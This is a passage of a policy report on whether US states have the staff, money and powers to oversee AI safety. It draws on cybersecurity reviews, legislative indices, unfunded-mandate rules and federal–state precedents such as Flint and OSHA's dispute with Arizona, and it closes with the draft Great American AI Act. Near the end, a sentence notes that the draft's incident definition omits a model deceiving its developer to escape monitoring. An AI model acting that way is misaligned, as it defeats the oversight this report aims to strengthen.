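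That centre also runs the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a yearly self-assessment in which governments rate themselves from 1 to 7, with a recommended minimum of 5. In the 2023 round, 22 of 48 participating states reached that minimum, according to GL Solutions' *States Fail to Meet Recommended Cybersecurity Goals*, a software vendor's blog post. StateScoop's *Local governments need more cyber funding, report finds* gives the same share, 46%. The median state was therefore a little below the minimum. The 2024 round covered 4,151 organisations, but 85% of them were local, according to Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025), so its overall averages are a poor measure of states. The centre publishes only anonymised totals, so nobody can use the review to identify the top or bottom state.

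The scores themselves need care. A body can earn a 5 for a security measure that it is still putting in place, or for one that it has formally decided to do without after a risk assessment. Virginia is a useful check because it publishes its own results alongside its audit records. Its agencies rated themselves 5.65 on average in 2024, slightly above their peers in other states. In the same year:

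- Only 24% of agencies had fully met their three-year obligation to audit their systems, and another 45% had met it in part.
- Only 28% had fully met the equivalent obligation for risk assessments.
- The average unresolved audit finding was 1,102 days old.

The agencies also rated themselves lower on responding to and recovering from incidents than on identifying risks and protecting systems. A state office that takes AI incident reports would need the skills they rated lowest. These results don't make Virginia a bad performer. State law requires it to report its audit results, and a state that rated itself 5.65 and released no audit data would look better but might be worse.

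Organisations that had taken part for nine years running also scored 41% higher than first-time participants, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges*. Some of this gap surely reflects improvement, as the centre suggests, but better-run organisations may also be more likely to keep taking part, and people get better at filling in the form.

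### Squire's index of legislatures

Only one of these measures ranks every state by name, and it covers legislatures. *A Squire Index Update* (Squire 2023) compares each state legislature with Congress on members' pay, days in session and staff per member, then averages the three. A score of 1 would mean equality with Congress. The table gives the 2021 scores for the states that matter most here, along with a version that leaves out days in session.

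| | Full index, 2021 | Rank | Pay and staff only | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.732 | 1 | 0.681 | 1 |
| New York | 0.699 | 3 | 0.526 | 2 |
| Illinois | 0.331 | 10 | 0.288 | 5 |
| Colorado | 0.269 | 19 | 0.163 | 22 |
| *Median state* | 0.235 | | 0.136 | |
| Texas | 0.215 | 27 | 0.182 | 19 |
| Virginia | 0.149 | 38 | 0.118 | 28 |
| Utah | 0.101 | 46 | 0.061 | 42 |
| New Hampshire | 0.062 | 50 | 0.006 | 50 |

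The order of states at the top and bottom is fairly reliable, and the scores for 1979 and 2021 correlate at 0.83. The distances between states are less reliable. California's score is almost twelve times New Hampshire's in the full index, but only about five times when Squire averages session days over four years instead of two, because New Hampshire had reported far more days in the earlier years. The pandemic also kept some legislatures formally open for much of 2020, which may have inflated their scores.

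The index predicts some relevant behaviour. In the research Squire reviews, legislatures with more staff, pay and time adopt more complex regulation and introduce more bills on scientific subjects. Weaker legislatures copy more bills from elsewhere and leave more drafting to civil servants. But the index can't measure the agency that has to carry out the law. Utah has one of the weakest legislatures in the country by this measure, but it had a dedicated AI office before New York did.

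None of these three sources measures the staff or budgets of attorneys general's offices, which is a serious gap because those offices bring the penalty cases under all three frontier laws. Until someone collects the data, a planner has to ask each office how many lawyers work on technology cases, how many technologists support them and how many of those cases are already open.

### Passing laws and applying them

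Counting a state's AI laws is an easy but imperfect way to measure whether it can oversee AI safety. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied which states produce such laws in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, which examined 385 state bills for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of traits that tend to go with an outcome but doesn't estimate how much each trait contributes.

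The paper links two combinations of traits to states introducing many AI bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a relatively young population, and high income per person with a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois had both combinations. States tended to introduce few bills if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population and a Republican governor. The paper concludes that either a lack of capacity or a lack of political appetite can stop a state from legislating.

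The distinction is useful for planners because money and training can help with the capacity barrier but will do little about the other barrier. However, the paper measures capacity mainly through income and poverty. It has no data on engineers, investigators or budgets for oversight, so it can't show that a rich state can apply the laws it passes.

The party pattern may also be fading. The two states that enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025, California and New York, were both under Democratic control. In the first half of 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control enacted such laws or similar ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). All fourteen now have a law to apply, though some probably have little technical capacity.

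*How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) found that New York had introduced the most AI bills in 2025, while Texas had passed the most. A follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), found that richer and better-educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates. It suggests that these states attempt more ambitious laws, which attract more opposition. Bills also tended not to pass in states with few highly skilled workers, perhaps because legislators there had fewer experts to consult. These explanations are partly guesswork, and many of the bills were still pending when the data ended in October 2025.

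A state can also pass many AI laws without ever taking on the job of investigating a company. Bills on what the researchers call responsible governance, which they describe as mostly standard institution-building, passed 39% of the time, compared with 16% for bills on transparency and trust.

Colorado is the clearest case of a state that could pass AI laws faster than it could implement them. DU-CAID's *State Spotlight* reports that the state had introduced more than 108 AI bills since 2021 and signed thirteen core AI laws by early 2026. Yet Colorado postponed and then replaced its main AI Act before anyone had to comply with it, so the state gained no experience enforcing it. Politics and lawsuits explain much of that retreat, so it does not prove that Colorado lacked the staff to implement the law.

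Study committees are an even weaker sign of capacity. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up an AI committee and 18 of those had published a report. The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks, and their discussion of risks was often cursory. A committee can still help a state that is starting from nothing by putting officials in touch with outside experts, but a state that has only a committee has nobody to respond when a model fails.

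Copying bills from other states makes a state's laws an even less reliable sign of its technical capacity. If weaker legislatures borrow more of their bills, a state with no AI specialists can end up with a statute almost identical to California's, and the text then reflects California's capacity.

### A checklist for placing a state

The cut-offs below are judgements, and a planner with better local information should change them. Each answer should come with evidence, such as a staff list, a finished test or a record of a drill.

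| | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | At least three people who have tested models | One or two, or a standing contract | None |
| Pay | Specialists stay for several years | Posts fill, but people soon leave | Posts stay empty |
| Budget | Recurring and separate | Part of a general IT or legal budget | A one-off grant, or nothing |
| Power to demand documents | Before suing, for every AI law the state enforces | Before suing, for consumer protection only | Only after suing |
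| Model testing | The office can reproduce a reported failure itself | A university or contractor can do it within weeks | The state relies on the company's account |
| Time to mobilise | A specialist reads a report the same day, weekends included | Within three working days | Nobody knows |

A planner should grade a state separately for each function, using its lowest mark on the rows the function needs rather than an average of the rows. Enforcement depends most on document powers and specialist staff, while incident response depends most on testing and speed.

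California comes closest to being strong. It has the best-resourced legislature, a dedicated programme in the attorney general's office and a record of acting within weeks. On the available evidence, its weak point is testing, since it was still asking xAI whether the images had stopped.

Virginia's capacity looks middling, judging by its cybersecurity record. It has documented procedures and central teams that audit smaller agencies, but problems go unresolved for about three years. A drill would show whether an AI report would go unresolved for as long.

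The security chief of one state with little technical capacity told NASCIO and Deloitte, which keep their respondents anonymous, "We don't even have a SOC [security operations centre] at the state level", and said that the state paid vendors for that work. Such a state could safely adapt another government's guidance for its own schools and clinics, but it should not be the only reader of a frontier developer's incident report.

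## Paying for the work

With a steady budget, a state can meet several items on that checklist, because it can hire and keep specialists and pay for testing. A transfer of oversight therefore needs a realistic cost estimate and a committed funder. Earlier federal programmes had problems with both.

### What the new duties involve

California's SB 53 spreads its work over four parts of the state government, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill:

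- The Office of Emergency Services, besides handling incident reports, runs a confidential channel for developers' internal risk assessments and sends the Legislature a yearly summary of incidents.
- The attorney general reports each year on whistleblower complaints, besides suing for penalties.
- The Department of Technology reconsiders the law's definitions every year.
- The Government Operations Agency, if the Legislature provides the money, convenes a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing.

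Much of the work is steady paperwork that one or two people in each office could probably handle. The expensive part is staying ready for a serious incident, which may not happen for years, and a budget based on the number of reports won't cover that.

Late amendments made the law cheaper to run. They removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers are covered, and they limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. The narrower definition saves staff time, but the state will also receive fewer reports of near misses.

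Illinois splits the work between two offices and Colorado gives nearly all of it to its attorney general, so the dollar total for one state's law is a poor guide to the cost of another's. The most useful number in a legislature's fiscal analysis is how many positions each agency requested. A planner should get that number for each of these laws and check whether any of the positions is for someone who can test an AI model.

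As a rough estimate, hiring eight specialists in every state at $200,000 each would cost $1.6 million per state and $80 million nationally. That salary is probably low for people who could work at an AI company, and the total excludes computing, lawyers and expert witnesses.

### The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act

An unfunded mandate is a duty that one level of government places on another without providing the money to carry it out. Congress passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act (UMRA) in 1995, after years of complaints from state and local officials. The act tries to make Congress consider the cost of such mandates before imposing them, but it does not forbid them.

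When a committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) checks whether the bill would place an enforceable duty on state, local or tribal governments. If so, CBO estimates their combined direct cost in each of the first five years. The threshold for that cost was $50 million a year in 1996 and rises with inflation. The threshold for duties on private companies started at twice that level and is now $214 million, according to CBO (2026), so the threshold for governments should be about $107 million.

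If a bill exceeds the threshold without funding the duty, any member can raise a point of order, an objection that the chamber should not consider the bill. The rule has no effect unless a member objects, and even then a simple majority in the House can vote to proceed. The Senate has switched several times between requiring a simple majority to proceed and requiring 60 votes.

Formal objections to unfunded mandates rarely succeed in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021) counted 14,381 CBO estimates from 1996 to 2020. CBO identified a duty on governments in 1,615 of them and a duty above the cost threshold in 127. Members raised the objection 67 times and won three times, always against a minimum wage increase. Between 2009 and 2016, House members often used it to get ten minutes of debate on an unrelated issue.

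State officials argue that the act has most of its effect before a vote. They have a point, since sponsors have rewritten bills to stay below the threshold, and nobody can count the mandates that members decided not to propose. But a determined majority can still pass mandates that exceed the threshold. The 2025 budget law, from which the Senate removed the AI moratorium, requires states to contribute matching funds for food assistance, and CBO (2025) found that the law's mandates exceeded the threshold.

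### What the act leaves out

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act (UMRA) does not cover most of the ways Congress would be likely to hand AI oversight to the states. It excludes the conditions on most federal grants, because a state can turn the money down, and duties in voluntary programmes. It also excludes provisions on national security, emergency assistance and discrimination. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order states to run a federal regulatory programme, so a deliberate transfer would almost certainly be formally voluntary and fall outside the act.

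Under the draft Great American AI Act, for example, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' non-public safety information, and they would share enforcement with the federal Attorney General, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the draft. A state that opted in would need staff who could understand the information, but their salaries would probably not count as a mandate cost under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act (UMRA).

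Even if the courts allowed a direct order, its cost could stay below UMRA's $107 million threshold. Pay for the eight specialists in each state would exceed that amount only if it averaged more than about $268,000 apiece. Because the threshold applies to the national total, a duty that is heavy for only a few states can fall below it. UMRA also requires CBO to assume that governments comply as efficiently as possible, which is least realistic for a state with no specialists.

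The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act (UMRA) requires federal agencies to estimate the cost of their major rules, but it exempts independent regulators, including the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission. The December 2025 order enlisted both agencies against state AI laws. The act also has little bearing when the federal government stops providing a service and states have to replace it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to measure how much the act misses. GAO's *Unfunded Mandates* (2004) found that 5 of the 377 statutes enacted in 2001 and 2002 contained mandates at or above the thresholds. At least 43 others imposed requirements that the affected governments or businesses might consider unfunded mandates. When GAO later asked interested groups about the act, they raised its coverage far more often than any other issue.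 A few public interest groups, however, thought the narrow coverage was a strength, perhaps because they worried that a broader act would make it harder to set national standards.

UMRA's rule on promised funding is worth copying into any transfer of AI oversight. Under that rule, a bill that promises future appropriations counts as funded only if it gives the amount for each year and provides a way to scale back or end the duty if the money falls short. With a similar clause, a state that lost its funding could openly stop doing part of the work. Without one, it might keep the legal duty but have nobody to read the reports.

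### REAL ID

REAL ID, the federal standard for driver's licences, shows how far off an early cost estimate can be. A 2004 law first required states to meet federal standards for licences and other identity documents. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to cost state and local governments more than $100 million over 2005 to 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2005, Congress replaced the licence provisions with the stricter REAL ID Act. The next year, three associations of state officials estimated the cost at more than $11 billion over five years. In its 2008 final rule, the Department of Homeland Security estimated the states' costs at about $3.9 billion. Federal grants came to a few hundred million dollars, less than a tenth of even the department's estimate.

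These estimates cover different requirements and periods, and the state associations had an incentive to estimate high. But even the department, which wanted the programme to go ahead, gave an estimate far above what Congress had heard in 2004. Much of the cost depended on details that the department settled only when it wrote the rules. The cost of an AI statute that leaves its technical standards to an agency would be hard to estimate for the same reason.

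The REAL ID Act required federal agencies to refuse non-compliant state licences for purposes such as boarding a plane, but it did not directly order states to issue compliant ones. Several state legislatures responded by voting not to take part. The government repeatedly postponed the original deadline of May 2008, and airport enforcement began only in May 2025.

Money was one cause of the delay, along with many states' privacy objections and the pandemic. The federal government had paid for little of the work, and its only real penalty would have fallen on travellers. A similar delay would do more damage in AI oversight, because after 17 years the standards would describe models that nobody used any more.

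### When federal support for MS-ISAC ended

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is a closer parallel, because it gave governments shared expertise that many could not afford. For more than 20 years, federal money let it offer free membership. In March 2025 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget, and the rest of its federal money ended that September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). CISA called this the planned end of an agreement and said it would support governments directly with grants, free tools and its own experts, although the agency was itself shrinking.

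Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, compared the centre's membership on the day the money ended with its membership eight months later.

| | When federal funding ended | Eight months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 | 41% |
| Local and other bodies | 18,518 | 5,595 | 30% |
| All members | 18,574 | 5,618 | 30% |

Small governments left at a higher rate than states did, even though the lowest fee, for members with budgets under $25 million, was only $1,495 a year. More than half of the local bodies that remained did so because their state paid for everyone. When Washington State left because of its budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies also lost access. Connecticut found the money but was not sure it could keep paying. Kentucky reviewed its own programmes and decided membership was not worth the cost.

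These figures measure lost support, not whether the governments that left suffered more attacks. Some of them probably rarely used the service. The centre's chief executive says its threat information is as good as before, but he is also trying to sell memberships. Still, an alert based on an attack on one member helps protect the others, so each departure can slightly weaken the service for those who stay.

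By November 2026, sixteen states had memberships covering every level of government. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had introduced a bill to restore the federal money.

### The state cybersecurity grants

The main federal grant for state and local cybersecurity became less dependable over the same period. Congress provided an average of $250 million a year from 2022 to 2025, according to CBO (2025). States had to spend at least 80% of it on services for local governments, which left little for their own specialists.

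Congress extended the authorisation of the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program only to September 30, 2026, according to NACo's *2025 appropriations tracker*. At the start of that month, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that restoring the grants was state chief information officers' top request to Congress. In November, technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). Bills in both chambers would continue the programme through 2033, and associations of state and local governments want $300 million a year, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026).

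The spending rules also kept changing, which could have made it hard for a small town to plan its budget. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) at first barred recipients from buying MS-ISAC services with the grants. In July 2026 it allowed them to buy individual services but not memberships that bundle several together, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The Center for Internet Security's undated notice, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, says the grants can now pay for membership too.

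FEMA also stopped requiring grant recipients to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, which could shrink one of the few national sources of data on what these governments can do.

### Where the money can come from

**General revenue** is the most flexible source because a state can spend it on any part of the work, including oversight of local AI uses that no developer fee would cover. But AI oversight then competes with schools and health care, and states now have to find money for food assistance too. An office's budget is easy to cut after two years without a major incident, even if luck is the reason there wasn't one.

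Fees on developers are better protected from state deficits. New York and Illinois both charge large frontier developers for the cost of oversight. Under the law the Illinois General Assembly passed, the emergency management agency estimates its costs for the year and bills each large developer for a share. It can also recover a deficit from earlier years, which helps if an incident costs more than expected. A company that doesn't file its yearly disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or only $365,000 a year.

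The Illinois law calls for "pro rata" shares without defining them. An equal split would charge a company with just over $500 million in revenue as much as one many times larger. The agency may also face pressure over its estimates, since the companies it oversees pay for every person it hires. The fee covers only the cost of administering the frontier law, so the agency can't use it to investigate a clinic's diagnostic software. If a federal law displaced the Illinois law, the fee would probably disappear too, and the state would have to find other work or money for the staff.

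Penalties are a poor way to pay salaries. The maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, would pay five specialists for a year at the salary assumed above, but the state would first have to pay for the investigation and win the case. An office that depended on penalties would have a reason to prefer easy, lucrative cases and would earn nothing from preventing a violation. In Illinois, penalties from the attorney general's lawsuits go into a fund for the attorney general's projects, so they do not directly support the agency that also reviews the incident reports.

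**Federal grants** can do the most for poor states, because the amount need not depend on what a state can raise itself. They are also the easiest source for outsiders to cut off or attach conditions to. Under the December 2025 order, for example, a state could lose some grants because of its AI laws. CBO also expected that the cybersecurity programme would cost $103 million to administer over 2025 to 2030, alongside $766 million in grants.

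The best mix is probably to fund frontier oversight with fees and oversight of local uses with general revenue. Grants are safer for training, equipment and other start-up costs than for permanent staff, and penalties should pay only for extras. A state with little money will still struggle to fund the local work from general revenue, which is the strongest reason for a federal contribution, preferably one that Congress commits several years ahead.

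### A shared centre for fifty states

States could also reduce the bill by sharing specialists. Suppose a national centre employed 40 of them and each state kept two liaison staff, who would pass on reports and know the local agencies. With everyone still costing $200,000, the comparison looks like this:

| | Eight specialists in every state | Shared centre with liaisons |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 400 | 140 |
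| Yearly cost | $80 million | $28 million |
| Average per state | $1.6 million | $560,000 |
| Compared with CAISI's $15 million appropriation | 5.3 times | 1.9 times |

The shared team could spend almost $1.5 million on each of its 40 specialists and still cost less than separate state teams. It could therefore compete for people whom almost no state could hire, and let some of them concentrate on cyberattacks or biological risks. It would also need only a tenth as many specialists, which may matter more than the money if fewer than 400 suitable people are willing to work for state governments.

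CAISI could host the centre, but not on its present budget. The 40 specialists alone would cost $8 million, more than half of its appropriation. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and the draft would also give CAISI new work, such as licensing the organisations that assess developers.

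By sharing a centre, states would give up some independence and speed. A mistake by the centre could mislead all fifty, whereas with separate teams, one state can investigate a problem that another has dismissed. States would also have to queue in busy weeks, so Wyoming might wait for help with a faulty benefits system while the centre handled a frontier model incident. Two liaisons working ordinary hours can cover at most 80 of the 168 hours in a week, so the centre would need to answer calls at night and at weekends. Over time, a state with only liaisons might also lose the ability to tell when the centre's advice was wrong.

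The laws on sharing information would also need to change. Illinois and California let officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to other parts of the state government. A centre inside CAISI would qualify to receive them, but one the states owned jointly might not.

The centre could also lose members, as MS-ISAC did. If all fifty states split the $8 million for specialists equally, each would pay $160,000. If only 21 stayed, the number left in MS-ISAC after eight months, each would pay about $381,000, and more would have a reason to leave. Charging by population would help small states, since Wyoming would owe about $14,000 and California a little over $900,000, but the centre would then depend heavily on a few large members. States should therefore commit for several years at a time and give at least a year's notice before leaving, so the centre has time to replace the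 money before it loses its staff.

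## Approving, supervising and taking back state programmes

A national government that gives states money or specialists for AI oversight needs a way to check the states' work and step in when it goes badly. The United States has decades of experience with this from federally approved state programmes for radioactive materials, workplace safety and drinking water. Some have performed badly, but federal agencies seem never to have taken a whole programme away from a state that wanted to keep it.

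| | Radioactive materials | Workplace safety | Drinking water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Entry test | Adequate to protect health, and compatible with the federal programme | At least as effective as OSHA's programme | Rules no less strict than EPA's, with adequate enforcement |
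| Federal money | Training, but no operating grant | Up to half of the cost | Up to three-quarters of the cost, from a limited national fund |
| Regular review | About every four years | Every year | Every year |
| States taking part | About 40 | 21 for private employers, 6 more for public employees only | 49, all but Wyoming |
| Forced exit | After notice and a chance for a hearing, or at once in an emergency | After notice and a chance for a hearing | After notice and a chance for a hearing |

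### Radioactive materials

Hospitals, factories and laboratories use radioactive materials for work such as treating cancer and checking welds. Since 1959, federal law has let a state take over most of the licensing and inspection of these materials by signing an agreement with the federal government. Nuclear power plants stay under federal control. The states that have signed, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls Agreement States, now oversee more than four-fifths of the country's licences for such materials.

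Before a state can join, its governor must certify that its programme is adequate to protect public health and safety. The NRC must agree, and must also find the programme compatible with its own. To be compatible, basic dose limits must be essentially the same everywhere, but in many other areas a state may be stricter. The process usually takes several years, partly because the state has to hire and train people before it takes over any licences.

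The NRC then reviews each programme about every four years. Its review teams include staff from other Agreement States and examine staffing and training, overdue inspections, the quality of licensing decisions and the handling of incidents. The NRC reviews its own regional offices the same way, which makes it harder for a state to complain of a double standard.

A state that does poorly faces closer monitoring, then probation, then suspension or termination of the agreement. In 2013 the NRC put Georgia on probation, and Georgia improved enough to keep its programme. The NRC has never terminated an agreement against a state's wishes, though Idaho gave its programme back in 1991.

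GAO, Congress's auditor, has tested the licensing system by applying for licences for fake companies. In 2007 the NRC gave GAO's investigators a licence within 28 days, without visiting the company. The investigators withdrew a parallel application in Maryland, an Agreement State, after officials there said they would inspect the site. When GAO repeated the test in 2016, one of its three fake companies got a licence, from an Agreement State. These tests are too few to rank state and federal regulators, but they show that the supervising agency may have the same weakness it is looking for in the states.

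### Workplace safety

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state can enforce workplace safety instead of OSHA if its plan is "at least as effective" as the federal programme. The state must show that it has the legal powers, qualified staff and money to carry out the plan. When OSHA issues a new standard, the state normally has six months to adopt it or an equally protective one.

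OSHA approves state programmes in stages. After initial approval, it can still enforce the law alongside the state. If the state later meets staffing benchmarks and performs well for at least a year, OSHA can grant final approval and withdraw from most enforcement there. Final approval is a poor guide to a programme's quality. California and Washington, which run two of the larger programmes, have never received it, while Arizona received it in 1985.

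OSHA evaluates all state plans every year and investigates complaints about how states run them. It tightened this supervision after a string of construction deaths in Las Vegas led it to examine Nevada's programme in 2009. Even so, the Labor Department's inspector general concluded in 2011 that OSHA had not determined whether state programmes were as effective as its own. OSHA mostly counted activities such as inspections and had no agreed way to measure their effect on safety. An AI agency could easily make the same mistake if it judged states by how many incident reports they had opened.

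The available figures show large differences in how states enforce the law. States with their own plans cover about two-fifths of American workers but often carry out more inspections in total than OSHA does. Their fines are lower. OSHA's average penalty for a serious violation in 2022 was roughly twice the state average, according to figures compiled by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. Alison Morantz's 2009 study of construction safety also found that state inspectors used penalties more sparingly than federal inspectors did. Lower fines don't prove that workers were less safe, since more frequent inspections could make up for them.

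Staffing was the main problem when GAO examined the state programmes in 2013. States had tight budgets and lost trained inspectors to employers that paid more, including OSHA. Hawaii's programme shrank so much after budget cuts that in 2012 the state agreed to share enforcement with OSHA while it rebuilt. Hawaii's consent made this partial takeover much easier to arrange than a forced one.

A state can also withdraw suddenly. California's governor, George Deukmejian, stopped funding the state's private-sector programme in 1987 to save money, so OSHA had to cover the country's largest state workforce at short notice. Voters restored the programme the next year.

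### OSHA's dispute with Arizona

In April 2022 OSHA proposed to revoke its final approval of Arizona's plan. It had complained for about a decade that the state was slow to adopt federal standards or adopted weaker ones. For example, Arizona had once let many home builders work without fall protection at heights of up to 15 feet, when the federal threshold was 6 feet. The state had also failed to raise its maximum penalties in line with OSHA's and to adopt an emergency COVID-19 standard for health care workers.

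The proposal was milder than full withdrawal. Arizona would have kept its plan, but OSHA could also have enforced federal law there. Even this required OSHA to publish a notice, take public comments and offer a hearing. Meanwhile, Arizona changed its law on penalties and emergency standards and adopted several of the missing rules. OSHA dropped the proposal in February 2023.

The threat therefore got results, but only after years of complaints. A threat of full withdrawal would have been less credible because OSHA would have had to take over the state's work. Suppose a state plan costs $10 million a year and OSHA pays half. Taking it over at the same cost would double OSHA's bill to $10 million, and OSHA would have to find inspectors in a state it had left decades earlier. Many states pay more than their required half, which makes the increase larger. State officials can work this out, so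 they have little reason to fear withdrawal unless OSHA has spare staff.

### Drinking water and Flint

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 lets states take the lead in supervising water systems, an arrangement called primacy. To qualify, a state must have rules at least as strict as EPA's and be able to inspect water systems, keep records, penalise violations and provide safe water in an emergency. EPA's regional offices review each programme every year. A separate emergency power lets EPA act directly if contaminated water may seriously endanger people and the state and local authorities have not done enough.

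EPA judges states mostly on data they supply. In 2011 GAO reported that audits of 14 states found they had misreported or failed to report 26% of violations of health standards and 84% of violations of monitoring rules. A state with a weak programme could therefore look better than one that found and reported its problems.

Flint, Michigan, is the best-known failure of this system. In April 2014 the city, under an emergency manager appointed by the state, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using the Flint River to save money. Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality let the city monitor the water for two six-month periods first, instead of requiring it to add chemicals that stop water from corroding pipes. The river water corroded the pipes and carried lead into people's homes.

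In February 2015, EPA's regional office learned of very high lead readings in one family's house in Flint. When it asked about corrosion treatment, state officials said that the city had a programme, but in April they admitted that it had none. In June an EPA specialist, Miguel Del Toral, wrote a memo warning of a risk to the whole city. EPA staff spent the summer pressing the state to act, and Flint returned to Detroit's water in October, after local doctors published evidence of rising lead levels in children's blood. EPA did not issue an emergency order until January 21, 2016.

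EPA's inspector general concluded in October 2016 that the agency had the authority and enough information to issue that order as early as June 2015, seven months before it did. The regional office had held back partly because it believed the state's own actions prevented it from stepping in. The inspector general disagreed, because those actions were not protecting residents. In a fuller report in 2018, the inspector general blamed unclear responsibilities, poor communication and weak oversight within EPA, as well as the state's failures.

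EPA could have protected Flint without revoking Michigan's primacy, but it was reluctant to use the faster power it had. The difficulty of revoking primacy therefore does not explain the delay. Officials who work with a state every week may give it the benefit of the doubt for too long, especially when the state controls the information. An AI regulator could face the same problem if a state office assured it that a developer had fixed a model.

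### Conditions for taking a function back

These cases suggest that a national body handing AI oversight to states should keep several limited ways to intervene, with full withdrawal as a last resort. It should also be able to take back one function at a time, since a state may be weak at only one.

The triggers should rely on evidence that the national body collects itself, such as the results of unannounced drills. The deadlines in this example are judgements, but having a deadline matters more than its exact length.

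| What goes wrong | What the national body does | When |
|---|---|---|
| The state fails a drill or loses its only specialist | Lends a specialist and requires a written recovery plan | Within 30 days |
| The state fails a second drill | Reads every incident report alongside the state | Within a week |
| The state can't assess a report that may involve a danger to life | Takes over that incident, or records in writing why it won't | The same day |
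| The state has not recovered after a year | Takes over incident response, while the state keeps guidance and any enforcement it does well | At the start of the next budget year |

Requiring officials to explain in writing why they have not intervened is meant to prevent another crisis like Flint's. It would make someone responsible for a decision to wait and give an inspector general a record to check.

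The national body also needs staff who already do the work it would take over. The NRC still licenses materials in about ten states, and OSHA still covers private employers in most of the country, so both have working teams that could expand. EPA directly supervises drinking water only in Wyoming, the District of Columbia and most tribal lands, so it has much less spare capacity. If all fifty states took on an AI function, the national body might lose the ability to perform it. The shared centre of 40 specialists described earlier would help, but if five states failed at once and each needed two specialists, the takeovers would occupy a quarter of its staff.

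If the national body takes over a function such as incident response, it should also receive the part of the state's grant or developer fees that paid for it. The state should have a clear way to get the function back, for instance by passing two drills in a row. Otherwise, it will have little reason to rebuild its office.

All this works only if a state has accepted federal supervision. California, New York and Illinois passed their own frontier AI laws, so a federal agency has no delegated authority to take back from them. It could supervise them only if they agreed, or if Congress replaced their laws with a federal scheme.

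### The draft Great American AI Act

The most detailed proposal for such a scheme is the draft Great American AI Act, which would move most oversight of frontier AI to the federal government and give states a share of the enforcement. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published it for comment on June 4, 2026, with support from two other Republicans and two other Democrats (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

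The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would put CAISI in charge. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for these documents.

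The draft's incident rules would be stricter than the state laws in some ways and weaker in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, so it could cover more near misses. But unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

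Every large developer would also have to hire a CAISI-licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, to audit it every six months. The auditor would check compliance and judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which the draft defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. CAISI would have to revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence from the AI industry, used obsolete methods or approved models whose precautions proved inadequate.

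This goes well beyond the Illinois audit, in which the auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. Developers would choose their auditors in both systems, but under the draft an auditor that was too lenient could lose its licence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, supports the approach. However, he points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that while CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or give it access, it isn't clear what would happen if the developer ignored the auditor's advice.

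State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports, the audit reports and developers' assessments of risks from their internal use of models. An auditor that found a violation posing an imminent catastrophic risk would have seven days to refer it to the federal Attorney General and every state attorney general who had opted in. Those attorneys general could also sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or for a court order to make them comply.

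The federal Attorney General could join any such suit or displace it. If the federal government sued first, no state could sue the same developer over the same violations while that case continued. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's case over any violations the two cases shared. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes this as a power to freeze and override any state lawsuit, which slightly overstates it. The state could continue with its other claims, and the pause would end if the federal case was dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. But a weak federal settlement might count as such a decision and permanently end the state's case.

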